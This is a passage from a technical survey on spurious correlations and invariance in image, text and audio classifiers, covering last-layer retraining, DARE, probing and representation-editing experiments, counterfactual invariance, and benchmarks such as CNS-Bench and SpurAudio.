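Le and colleagues' maps of where individual neurons respond show that some neurons respond to the lesion when there is no patch, but to the patch when there is one. They warn that such maps may be inaccurate, but their accuracy figures also suggest that the model responds to the patch. After retraining, the model was right on 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, 13 points more than without one, and the gap for benign lesions was 18 points. If the patch simply pushed predictions towards "benign", it would lower accuracy on malignant lesions. The new layer may instead have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, because Le and colleagues had pasted the patches onto the malignant images digitally.

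Retraining the last layer also shifts large image classifiers only part of the way toward using shape. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

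### Are the features good enough for new environments?

The test images in Waterbirds have the same two kinds of background as the training images. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked whether ERM's features are also good enough in an environment that was absent from training. They trained networks with ERM on DomainBed's training environments and froze the features. Then they deliberately cheated by fitting a linear classifier to images from every environment, including the test environment, but not to the images used for scoring.

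This classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points, and its accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the environments. The same cheating didn't reliably give good accuracy with the original ImageNet features, so ERM must have added something useful.

However, sufficient features need not be invariant. In Colored MNIST with reversed colours, a last layer fitted only to the test environment could reach 90% accuracy from colour alone. Fitting one classifier to all the environments makes this harder, but the classifier can still use whatever happens to be predictive in the test environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves note that sufficient features may not correspond to anything meaningful.

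Without cheating, the right weights have to come from the training environments alone. The method proposed by Rosenfeld and colleagues, DARE, adjusts the frozen features $x$ separately in each environment and fits one set of weights $\beta$ to the result:

$$\min_\beta\sum_e\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\bigr)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for all } e.$$

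Here $\ell$ is the classification error, $k$ is the number of classes, and $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives the features the same spread in every environment and removes the correlations between them. The condition requires an environment's average features to give every class the same probability, so the environment itself can't shift the prediction toward any class. In a new environment, DARE uses the average of the adjustments from the training environments.

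The average accuracies over held-out environments, all with the same frozen features, were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

DARE's largest gain over ERM is about 3 points, far less than the gain from cheating over the best methods. Good features may be available, but weighting them correctly is still hard without data from the new environment.

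On DomainNet, IRM beats ERM by 2 points here, but it was 5.5 points behind when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained whole networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM may learn worse features, or may just be harder to optimise in a deep network. In either case, its low score with whole-network training wasn't good evidence against its way of choosing a final predictor.

### Is the representation or the classifier at fault?

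Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, turned the distinction between features and weights into a measurement. They calculate four error rates for a trained network:

1. The network's error in the training environments.
2. The lowest error in the test environment that any new final layer could reach with the same features.
3. The error in the test environment of a new final layer fitted to the training and test environments together.
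4. The network's ordinary error in the test environment.

An increase from the first error to the second means that the features don't separate the classes in the test environment. An increase from the second to the third means that they do, but in a way that conflicts with the training environments. An increase from the third to the fourth means that a good shared final layer exists, but training failed to find it. The first error and the three changes add up to the test error.

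We can apply this to the first two models in the table above, which have identical accuracy everywhere. The training environments are the usual two, where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time:

| Error | Contains digit and colour, uses colour | Contains only colour |
|---|---|---|
| Network, training environments | 15% | 15% |
| Best final layer for the test environment | 10% | 10% |
| Final layer fitted to all environments, on the test environment | 25% | 90% |
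| Network, test environment | 90% | 90% |

Both models have the same second error, but their third errors differ. The second is the same because the best final layer for the test environment reverses the link between colour and label. The third differs because colour matches the label only 60% of the time over all three environments, so a shared final layer uses the digit if the model represents it, and otherwise uses colour. The final layer accounts for 65 points of the first model's error. In the second model, 80 points come from a conflict between environments that no shared layer can resolve.

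Galstyan and colleagues also measured whether the environments can be told apart in the representation. They train a classifier $g$, of the same type as the network's final layer, to guess which of $K$ environments an example came from, and calculate

$$d=\max_g\,\mathrm{acc}(g)-\frac1K .$$

A value of 0 means the classifier can't do better than guessing. They calculate $d$ for the training environments, for the training and test environments together, and for examples that share a label.

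In one version of Colored MNIST, each environment has its own random colour for each digit. Nearly all the methods, including ERM, made the training environments indistinguishable from each other, but an unseen environment could still be told apart from them, and the error there was usually above 80%. The classes were easy to separate within each environment, so the failure came from conflicts between environments and from the final layer. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the environment. With the right penalty strength, it made all the environments indistinguishable and had 9% error in both training and test.

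In Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, how easily the hospitals could be told apart in a model's representation did not correlate with the model's error at an unseen hospital. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images and trained only a final layer on the tissue images. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in this network's representation, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a whole network trained with ERM from random initialization.

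Galstyan and colleagues conclude from these results that domain-invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy in new environments. The frozen network is enough to show that invariance isn't necessary. It is weaker evidence that making a representation more invariant does harm, because the two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

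Invariance across the training environments is not sufficient, nor is matching distributions that ignore the labels. Galstyan and colleagues prove that a stronger kind of invariance is sufficient. If the features for each label have the same distribution in all training and test environments, a network that makes no training errors also makes no test errors. Checking this condition requires labelled test data, as does calculating the last three errors.

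### What probes can and can't show

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a property from a representation, so a new last layer is a probe for the label. If a probe does well on new data, the representation contains information that this type of probe can use to predict the property.

The information a probe finds may only be correlated with the invariant feature. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell high digits from low ones on the Colored MNIST training images, using a representation that contains only colour. Colour agrees with the digit rule on 67.5% of those images, so the probe beats chance by 17.5 points without any information about shape. It would score 50% on images where colour is balanced across high and low digits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a similar example from language, where a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common each word is.

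A property can also be readable from a trained network even if training didn't put it there. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, could read a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A fair test therefore compares how accurately the property can be read from the trained network and from an untrained one.

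A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the representation may contain the feature in a form the probe can't detect. For example, if a representation has two components that are each $+1$ or $-1$, a linear probe can't detect whether they are equal, but a later layer of the network can.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the feature it detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models trained on tasks that didn't, and found that probes detected the property about equally well in both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a language model's internal features by how much a probe relied on them and, separately, by how much they affected the model's answers. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answers, though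 some did influence them.

How a probe is fitted can add to the problem. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network never uses correlates slightly with the property by chance. Ordinary regression can give such a direction a large weight if the representation hardly varies along it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) favour unused directions. It recommends choosing the penalty by how well the probe's direction works for editing the representation.

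It is also tempting to judge a feature's importance by how much of the representation it takes up. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then measured the share of variance that each feature $f$ explains in the representation $\phi$, which is in effect

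$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_f f-\phi\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi\|^2},$$

where $\phi$ has its mean subtracted and $W_f f$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi$ from the feature. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

A final layer can easily make up for such a difference. If one component is $10c$ for colour $c$ and another is $d$ for digit $d$, weights of 0.1 and 1 give colour and digit equal influence on the score, although colour accounts for 99% of the variance. Teaching the networks the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and rarer features took up less variance than common ones. In one experiment on images, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets shape, although both had learned to output both features. So colour's dominance in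 a representation isn't good evidence that it dominates the predictions.

### Editing the representation

To test directly whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the model's representation and see whether the output changes. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average representations with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from the representation of each test input. Edits along the easy feature's direction flipped the answers about that feature and left the others alone. The hard feature's direction, which had a tenth of the variance, worked just as well unless the edit was extremely large, and smaller edits were enough to flip its answers.

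This worked cleanly because the two features were independent. In the Waterbirds training images, bird type and background are so strongly correlated that the average difference between water and land pictures also contains about 84% of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, given the sizes of the four groups. An edit along the direction of that average difference would change the bird almost as much as the background. To isolate the background, the direction has to come from images in which bird type and background are balanced.

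Another kind of edit erases a feature. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's representations and measured how much its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

Swapping takes part of a model's representation of one input and inserts it while the model processes another. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. It counted perfectly on test images with 1 to 10 shapes. Each of its 12 layers holds one vector for every small patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which the network reads its answer.

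In the main experiment, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other only the square. Huang and Chang ran both images through the network, copied a vector from one run into the same layer of the other, and let the network finish. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's vector into the one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, as expected.

The middle layers gave a more surprising result. The square is in both images, but copying its vector from the two-shape image still changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. The square's vector must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from each kind of vector:

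| Vector | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does swapping it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, final layers | Yes | Yes |

A feature's presence in a model and the model's use of it can each occur without the other. The pattern held for 20 pairs of images, though the transfer was imperfect. When the full image had three shapes and the other had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's vector raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

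"No" in the last column means only that swapping that one vector had no effect. If several vectors hold the same information, swapping one may change nothing even though the network uses that information. For the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that the network may overwrite the summary vector later.

### Edits that create unfamiliar states

The main objection to such experiments is that an edit may put the network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose a representation has two components that always lie on a circle, with $h_1^2+h_2^2=1$. Copying the first component of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that for most shapes, enough swaps of single components will produce such states, and reports that three popular kinds of edit produce them in practice.

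A swap between two images' internal states can make an unused feature look important if it produces a state that no real input does. Suppose $v$ records the background as $+1$ or $-1$, and the rest of the network ignores it. Suppose also that $u$ is 0 for every real input, but that changing it would change the output. Write the state as $(v,u)$. If we replace the component along $(1,1)$ in an image's state $(-1,0)$ with the one from another image's state $(1,0)$, we get $(0,1)$. The output changes because $u$ is now 1, but it looks as if the network uses the background.

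*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated such dormant pathways in real networks but disagree about how common they are. It tests which warning signs work by adding pathways to a pretrained model, so that the harmful edits are known in advance. The added pathways have no effect on the model's ordinary prompts.

One practical check is to measure how far an edited state $a$ is from ordinary ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of ordinary states and flags an edit if

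$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}>2 .$$

It treats a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two outputs, and as suspect otherwise.

The threshold has to account for the number of components, because this distance grows with it. For normally distributed data with 768 components, the size of the vectors in Huang and Chang's network, a typical real state has a distance of about 28. The check can also miss impossible states. In the circle example, copying the first component of $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ gives $(0,0)$. If real states are spread evenly around the circle, that point is exactly at their mean, so its distance is 0 even though no real input produces it.

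## What do controlled changes to the input show?

If we change one feature of an input and hold the rest fixed, any change in the model's output comes from that feature. This is the most direct test of whether the model relies on it. Changing the input also avoids creating internal states that no input would produce, which can happen when we edit a network's internal state directly. An edited photograph may look odd, but the network processes it like any other picture, and people can check what changed.

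On Colored MNIST, we could turn every red digit green and every green digit red, then count how many of a model's answers change. A model that uses only the digit's shape would change none of its answers, one that uses only colour would change all of them, and one that follows colour on a random 30% of the images would change 30%. These results don't depend on how often colour matches the label. In an environment where colour is misleading on 25% of the images, all three models have 75% accuracy, but recolouring distinguishes them without using any labels.

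### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a definition. Let $Z$ be a feature that shouldn't matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

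For example, changing the gender of a sentence's subject should not change how positive a model thinks the sentence is.

We often can't produce the edited input. For example, we can't turn a review of a novel into the review the same person would have written about a toaster. But a counterfactually invariant predictor also shows a pattern on unedited data, and Veitch and colleagues proved that this pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

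Suppose that a model predicts from a review's text whether the customer gave the product a good rating, and that the rating influences what the customer writes. Customers rate 80% of books and 50% of kitchen gadgets as good. A model that uses only words of praise is right 90% of the time, whatever the product and the rating. It will still label a larger share of book reviews than of gadget reviews as positive, because more of the books are rated as good. A fair comparison of its predictions across products should therefore use reviews with the same rating.

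Now suppose that the model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, so the text comes first and causes the label. One website reviews only books, and its readers vote generously. They find 90% of well-argued reviews and 50% of poorly argued ones helpful. Another website reviews only gadgets, and its stricter readers find 50% and 10% helpful. Half the reviews on each site are well argued, and the predictor answers "helpful" for exactly those. The table gives the share of positive answers from both predictors:

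| Task | Reviews compared | Books | Gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rating (label causes text) | All | 74% | 50% |
| | Those with a good rating | 90% | 90% |
| Predict helpfulness (text causes label) | All | 50% | 50% |
| | Those voted helpful | 64% | 83% |

Neither predictor uses the product, but each passes only one of the two comparisons. A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy $f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp Z\mid Y$ when the label causes the input. It must satisfy $f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp Z$ when the input causes the label and a common cause, such as the website, links $Z$ to the label. In either case, someone who picked the wrong comparison would reject a good predictor.

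A predictor can also treat each class the same on average across backgrounds without being invariant to them. For example, a classifier might answer "cow" for animals that face left on grass or right on sand, and "camel" otherwise. If half the animals of each kind face each way on each background, it answers "cow" for 50% of the cows on grass and 50% of the cows on sand, and likewise for camels. Yet swapping the background would change every answer, and only editing individual pictures would reveal this.

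### Agreement and confidence

Some edits are easy to make, such as rotating a photograph or removing its colour. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, used both to compare 150 image classifiers. Their measure, *effective invariance*, combines agreement with confidence. If the model's top class is $\hat y$ for the original image, with probability $\hat p$, and $\hat y_t$ for the edited one, with probability $\hat p_t$, then

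$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if } \hat y_t=\hat y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model that predicts the same class before and after the change, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, scores 0.6 on that image, but it scores 0 if the predicted class changes. The model's overall score is the average over all test images.

Deng and colleagues included confidence because simpler distance measures can mislead. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over all the classes before and after the edit, the two sets of probabilities are close even when the top class changes.

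They calculated effective invariance on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on seven shifted test sets, including sketches, artworks and blurred pictures. On the four sets they compared, the correlation across models between accuracy and rotation invariance was between 0.91 and 0.93. They also tested a standard distance between the two sets of probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which should correlate negatively with accuracy. Its correlation was −0.86 on ordinary photographs but between −0.30 and +0.13 on the three shifted sets. Measuring only agreement or only confidence also worked less well on shifted data.

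The pattern held when one model was tested on many kinds of corrupted images. The correlation was above 0.90 for each of six networks. Measuring effective invariance requires no labels, so it could help people estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

A measure that ranks models almost as accuracy does is less useful for finding out which features a model has learned, because it can rarely identify a model that has high accuracy for the wrong reasons. The choice of edits also matters. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass can pass both rotation and mirroring tests, since the grass stays in the image.

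Including confidence also penalises justified uncertainty. On the original Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time. If its confidence is 75%, its effective invariance to recolouring is 0.75. If its confidence is an unjustified 95%, it scores 0.95, although it ignores colour in both cases. A model that predicts the same class for every image with 100% confidence gets a perfect score.

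### Why an untrained network can look invariant

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, proposed measures that leave accuracy and confidence out. They take a set $G$ of transformations, such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, and average the model's output over all of them:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(gx).$$

They then measure how far the individual outputs are from this average over a dataset $D$, using some distance $m$:

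$$\Delta_G(f)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D,\;g\in G}\;m\bigl(f(gx),\hat f(x)\bigr).$$

A perfectly invariant model scores 0. The same formula works for a network's final probabilities and for its representation. For the representation, Kvinge and colleagues also divide by the average distance between the representations of different images.

One experiment compared three kinds of network on rotated digits and several unfamiliar datasets: ordinary networks trained on randomly rotated images, networks with rotation symmetry built into their layers, and untrained networks with random weights. The untrained networks were by far the most invariant when measured by their final probabilities, but by far the least invariant when measured by their representations.

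Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. A network that gives nearly the same probabilities for every picture also gives nearly the same ones for a picture and its rotated copy. Dividing the change caused by rotation by the distance between different images corrects for this. Suppose rotation moves an untrained network's representation by 0.01 and two different images are 0.02 apart, which gives a score of 0.5. If rotation moves a trained network's representation by 1 and different images are 10 apart, its score is 0.1. The lower score means that the trained network is more invariant relative to the distance between different images.

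The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking even between trained networks. On rotated digits, the networks with built-in symmetry had more invariant representations than those without it when measured by ordinary distance, but less invariant ones when only the directions of the vectors were compared.

Kvinge and colleagues' measures require the transformations to form a mathematical group, which means, among other things, that each one can be undone by a transformation in the set. Rotations meet this requirement, but replacing a pasture with a beach doesn't, so these measures can't be used for invariance to backgrounds.

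### Adding snow by degrees

Image generators can make changes that no simple formula describes. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) contains 192,168 generated pictures of 100 kinds of object from ImageNet. The pictures cover 14 shifts, eight in artistic style and six in weather or air conditions such as snow and smog. Each shift has five levels of severity, plus an unshifted version.

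To control the severity, they trained a small set of extra weights for each combination of object and shift. They multiplied these weights by a scale $s$ and added them to the generator's own, so increasing $s$ makes the snow heavier or the drawing more cartoonish. They left the extra weights out of the first quarter of the generation steps, which determine the picture's layout, so that the object kept roughly the same shape.

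For each picture, they could then find a classifier's *failure point*, the lowest severity at which it gives a wrong answer:

$$s^*=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\},$$

where $c$ is the correct class. An average can hide this information. A classifier that loses 10 points of accuracy at every level has the same average loss as one that loses nothing at the first four levels and 50 points at the fifth.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that failures increased gradually with snow, but that many classifiers failed abruptly on cartoons at a scale of 1.5. For paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low severity and worse at high severity.

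Training mattered as well as architecture. Each classifier's score is its loss of accuracy divided by that of AlexNet, an early image network, so a lower score is better. Two transformers with the same architecture and training images scored 0.93 and 0.64. The one that scored 0.64 had first learned from the images without their labels.

A failure in heavy snow doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier relies on something spurious, because the snow may cover the animal. The cartoon failures suggest such reliance more strongly. Dünkel and colleagues think some classifiers may have labelled the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, the style changed the answer while the object was still visible.

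### Misleading background sounds

Testing whether a model relies on a correlation requires inputs in which the unwanted feature points to a wrong answer. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) made such inputs from sound recordings. Mixing two recordings is easier than replacing the background of a photograph. They combined sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds, such as church bells, that were 8 decibels quieter. They kept 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures after checking the recordings by ear for problems such as an inaudible background or an unintended extra sound.

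The task is to learn new classes from one or five labelled clips each. In the matched condition, the test clips of each class have the same backgrounds as its labelled examples. In the mismatched condition, the test clips have backgrounds that also occur with other classes. If every labelled cough has church bells in the background, a method that relies on the bells will do well in the matched condition and badly in the mismatched one.

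The table shows results with five labelled clips per class. All the methods used the representation from Qwen2-Audio-7B, a large pretrained audio model, and differed only in how they classified the clips:

| Method | Matched backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hela-VFA | 94.7% | 80.1% | 14.6 points |
| Baseline++ | 94.9% | 84.5% | 10.4 points |
| ProtoNet | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 points |
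| BD-CSPN | 95.8% | 88.9% | 7.0 points |
| Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 points |

The first three methods were almost equally accurate when backgrounds matched. When backgrounds differed, Hela-VFA lost about 5 points more than ProtoNet, which picks the class whose labelled examples are closest on average. ProtoNet itself lost 8 to 13 points with each of the four large audio models. The choice of classification method therefore made more difference than the choice of model.

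Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that a background mostly changes the length of a clip's vector in the representation, not its direction, so methods that depend on length mistake a new background for a new class. This can't fully explain the problem in the large models, because Baseline++ compares only directions and its gap was still slightly larger than ProtoNet's on Qwen2-Audio-7B. Proto-LP and BD-CSPN have another advantage because they use the other unlabelled test clips to work out how the classes are grouped.

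More labelled examples can widen the accuracy gap between the two conditions. With a small network and ProtoNet, the gap grew from 2.3 points with one labelled clip per class to 10.8 points with five. Accuracy rose in both conditions, but much more in the matched one, probably because the extra clips also made the backgrounds look more reliable.

A control condition used test clips with no background. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds and higher than with mismatched ones, which suggests that the methods benefit from a familiar background and are also misled by the wrong one. But part of the drop in accuracy from matched to clean clips might occur because clean clips differ from the labelled examples, which all had backgrounds.

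### Ignoring what should matter

A model that ignores its input passes every test in which an irrelevant feature changes. To rule it out, we also have to change the relevant feature and check that the output moves. On Colored MNIST, that means replacing a low digit with a high one, or the reverse, in the same colour:

| Model | Answers that change with colour | Answers that change with the digit |
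|---|---|---|
| Digit rule | 0% | 100% |
| Colour rule | 100% | 0% |
| Follows colour on 30% of images | 30% | 70% |
| Always answers 1 | 0% | 0% |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied networks that fail this second kind of test. They define the failure as a pair of inputs $x$ and $x^*$ that a person would put in different classes although the network's output is the same for both:

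$$o(x)\neq o(x^*),\qquad F(x)=F(x^*),$$

where $o$ is the person's answer. This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, where a change too small to matter to a person alters the network's answer.

To find such pairs, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, $z=(z_s,z_n)$. The classifier uses only $z_s$, which has one number per class, and ignores the rest. They took $z_s$ from one image and $\tilde z_n$ from another, and calculated the image that corresponds to the combination:

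$$x^*=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n).$$

The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as ordinary networks of the time, with an error of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant information. They tested this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that gave away the digit. An ordinary network's error was 0% in training and 73.8% once they removed the pixel. The training images still showed clear digits, but the pixel was enough to predict the label, so training did little to make the network learn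 the digits' shapes. Adding a training term that penalises leaving information about the label in $z_n$ reduced their reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

Training can make a network too insensitive to changes in its input. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that altered the correct answer.

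### Inputs that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues searched for excessive invariance without specifying a feature in advance. *Metamers* are inputs that differ physically but that a system treats as the same. To create one, they adjusted random noise step by step until a chosen layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. They then asked people which of 16 kinds of object the result showed.

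People usually recognised the object for early layers, but for the last layers of all ten standard image networks they did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still put these images in the same class as the original photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise. Training against small adversarial changes made metamers more recognisable, though not fully. This seems to conflict with Jacobsen's result, but Jacobsen searched for small changes to a real image that alter its correct class, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and allowed changes of any size.

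Out-of-distribution accuracy did not predict this kind of invariance. Across 26 image networks, accuracy on two out-of-distribution benchmarks had correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 with how well people recognised the metamers from the last layer, and neither was statistically significant. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people misclassified, so much of the excess invariance seems to be specific to each network.

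Metamers are hard to relate to ordinary use, because a camera is unlikely to produce an image of structured noise. The test also doesn't measure whether a model is any good. Feather and colleagues point out that a model would pass if it merely copied its input.

### What an edit can miss

Except for the search for metamers, all these tests require the researcher to choose which feature to change. A researcher who tested the one-pixel network by rotating, recolouring and blurring its images might never think to move a single pixel on the border.

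Deciding what to hold fixed can also be difficult. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits the apparent sex of people in photographs and requires everything that sex doesn't cause to stay the same. Whether the edit should remove a beard therefore depends on whether we treat beards as an effect of sex.

Edits can also change parts of the input they weren't meant to change. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) reports that one image generator altered the overall contrast of face photographs instead of the intended attribute. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, we might attribute the change to the wrong feature.

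Researchers have several ways to check an edit. Let $F(x,a,a')$ be the image that results from changing an attribute of $x$ from $a$ to $a'$. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) measures how much the image changes when the edit should do nothing, and how well a second edit restores the original:

$$d\bigl(x,F(x,a,a)\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigl\|x-F\bigl(F(x,a,a'),a',a\bigr)\bigr\|_1 .$$

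A generator that never changes anything would pass both checks, so someone also has to confirm that the attribute changed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a separate classifier for this, and also measures whether the edit went further than necessary. But that classifier learned from the same kind of data as the model under test, so it may have picked up the same spurious correlations. Human checks avoid this problem but are more expensive. In the study of edited faces, annotators judged whether the apparent sex had changed and whether everything else had stayed the same.

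CNS-Bench has similar problems. If the shift is too strong, the generator may no longer draw the intended object. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter that removed 88% of these failures, along with 12% of the good images. In a later human check, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right object. They also warn that the generator has its own biases, so a classifier's failure isn't always due to the intended shift.

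Finally, the result depends on whether we record the model's labels or its scores. Recolouring changes the scores of the colour-dependent predictor that gets a zero IRM penalty, but never its labels, so the predictor looks invariant if we count only changed labels. Counting changed labels can also exaggerate reliance, since a drop in probability from 51% to 49% changes the label, while a drop from 99% to 51% doesn't. It is safer to report both the share of labels that change and the average change in the score.

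## How can a measure of invariance itself be checked?

Researchers usually defend a new measure of invariance by showing that it correlates with out-of-distribution accuracy across many models. Much of the evidence for effective invariance and for the influence index is of this kind. The argument can be circular, because the measure is needed to detect models that have high out-of-distribution accuracy but rely on the wrong features. A measure that ranked models exactly as accuracy does would add nothing, and if the two rankings differ, the correlation can't show which one is wrong.

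Checking a measure of invariance by its correlation with accuracy can lead us to reject a correct measure, as an example on Colored MNIST shows. Suppose that several models follow colour on different fractions $r$ of the images and the digit on the rest, and that we correctly measure their invariance as $1-r$. In an environment where colour is misleading on 15% of the images, accuracy is $0.75+0.1r$. The correlation between the measure and accuracy is then −1, and someone who checked only this environment would reject the measure. Where colour is misleading on 90% of the images, accuracy is $0.75-0.65r$ and the correlation is +1.

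The choice of models can also produce a correlation between the measure and the accuracy. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) warns that if the models differ in only a few training settings, those settings may affect both.

### When the worst environment is known

Researchers can validly check a measure against accuracy when they have built the data themselves and know which environment is the worst. In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) made 101 Colored MNIST environments, in which colour agrees with the label on 0% to 100% of the images. A model that predicts only from colour is wrong on every image in one of these environments, while one that predicts only from the digit is wrong on 25% of the images in each.

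They used the 101 environments to check two ways of scoring a training method when only $N$ environments are available. One is the usual average error over held-out environments. The other is their own proposal, which adds part of the gap between the worst and best environments to the worst error:

$$\max_n R_n+\frac{1}{N-2}\Bigl(\max_n R_n-\min_n R_n\Bigr),$$

where $R_n$ is the error on environment $n$ when it is held out. We can apply this to three environments where colour matches the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time:

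| Model | Average error | Worst error | Worst error plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Digit rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The digit rule ranks first only in the last column. But if colour matched the label 90%, 89% and 88% of the time, the colour rule would score 14% and rank first again. The formula gives an upper limit on the true worst error only if the worst observed error is fairly close to the true one. Here it isn't, because the colour rule's true worst error is 100%.

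Hwang and colleagues compared 14 training methods using 12 selections of environments, each including at least one environment where the colours were mostly reversed. They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the methods, to check each measure against the true worst error. The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.91 for the new score and from −0.46 to 0.72 for the average error. The new score identified the best method in 25 of 36 runs, and the average error did so in 9.

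They also tested the score on photographs from PACS and VLCS, using 15 kinds of corruption to turn each collection's four environments into 64. The new score again had the higher rank correlation, though sometimes by very little (0.617 against 0.613 in one run). This is weaker evidence about invariance, because the worst of those 64 environments may be the one where the pictures are hardest to see.

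Even when the worst environment is known, a model's accuracy there isn't enough to determine what it has learned, because a model that always gives the same answer has better worst-case accuracy than one that follows the colour rule.

### Comparing learned weights with the true ones

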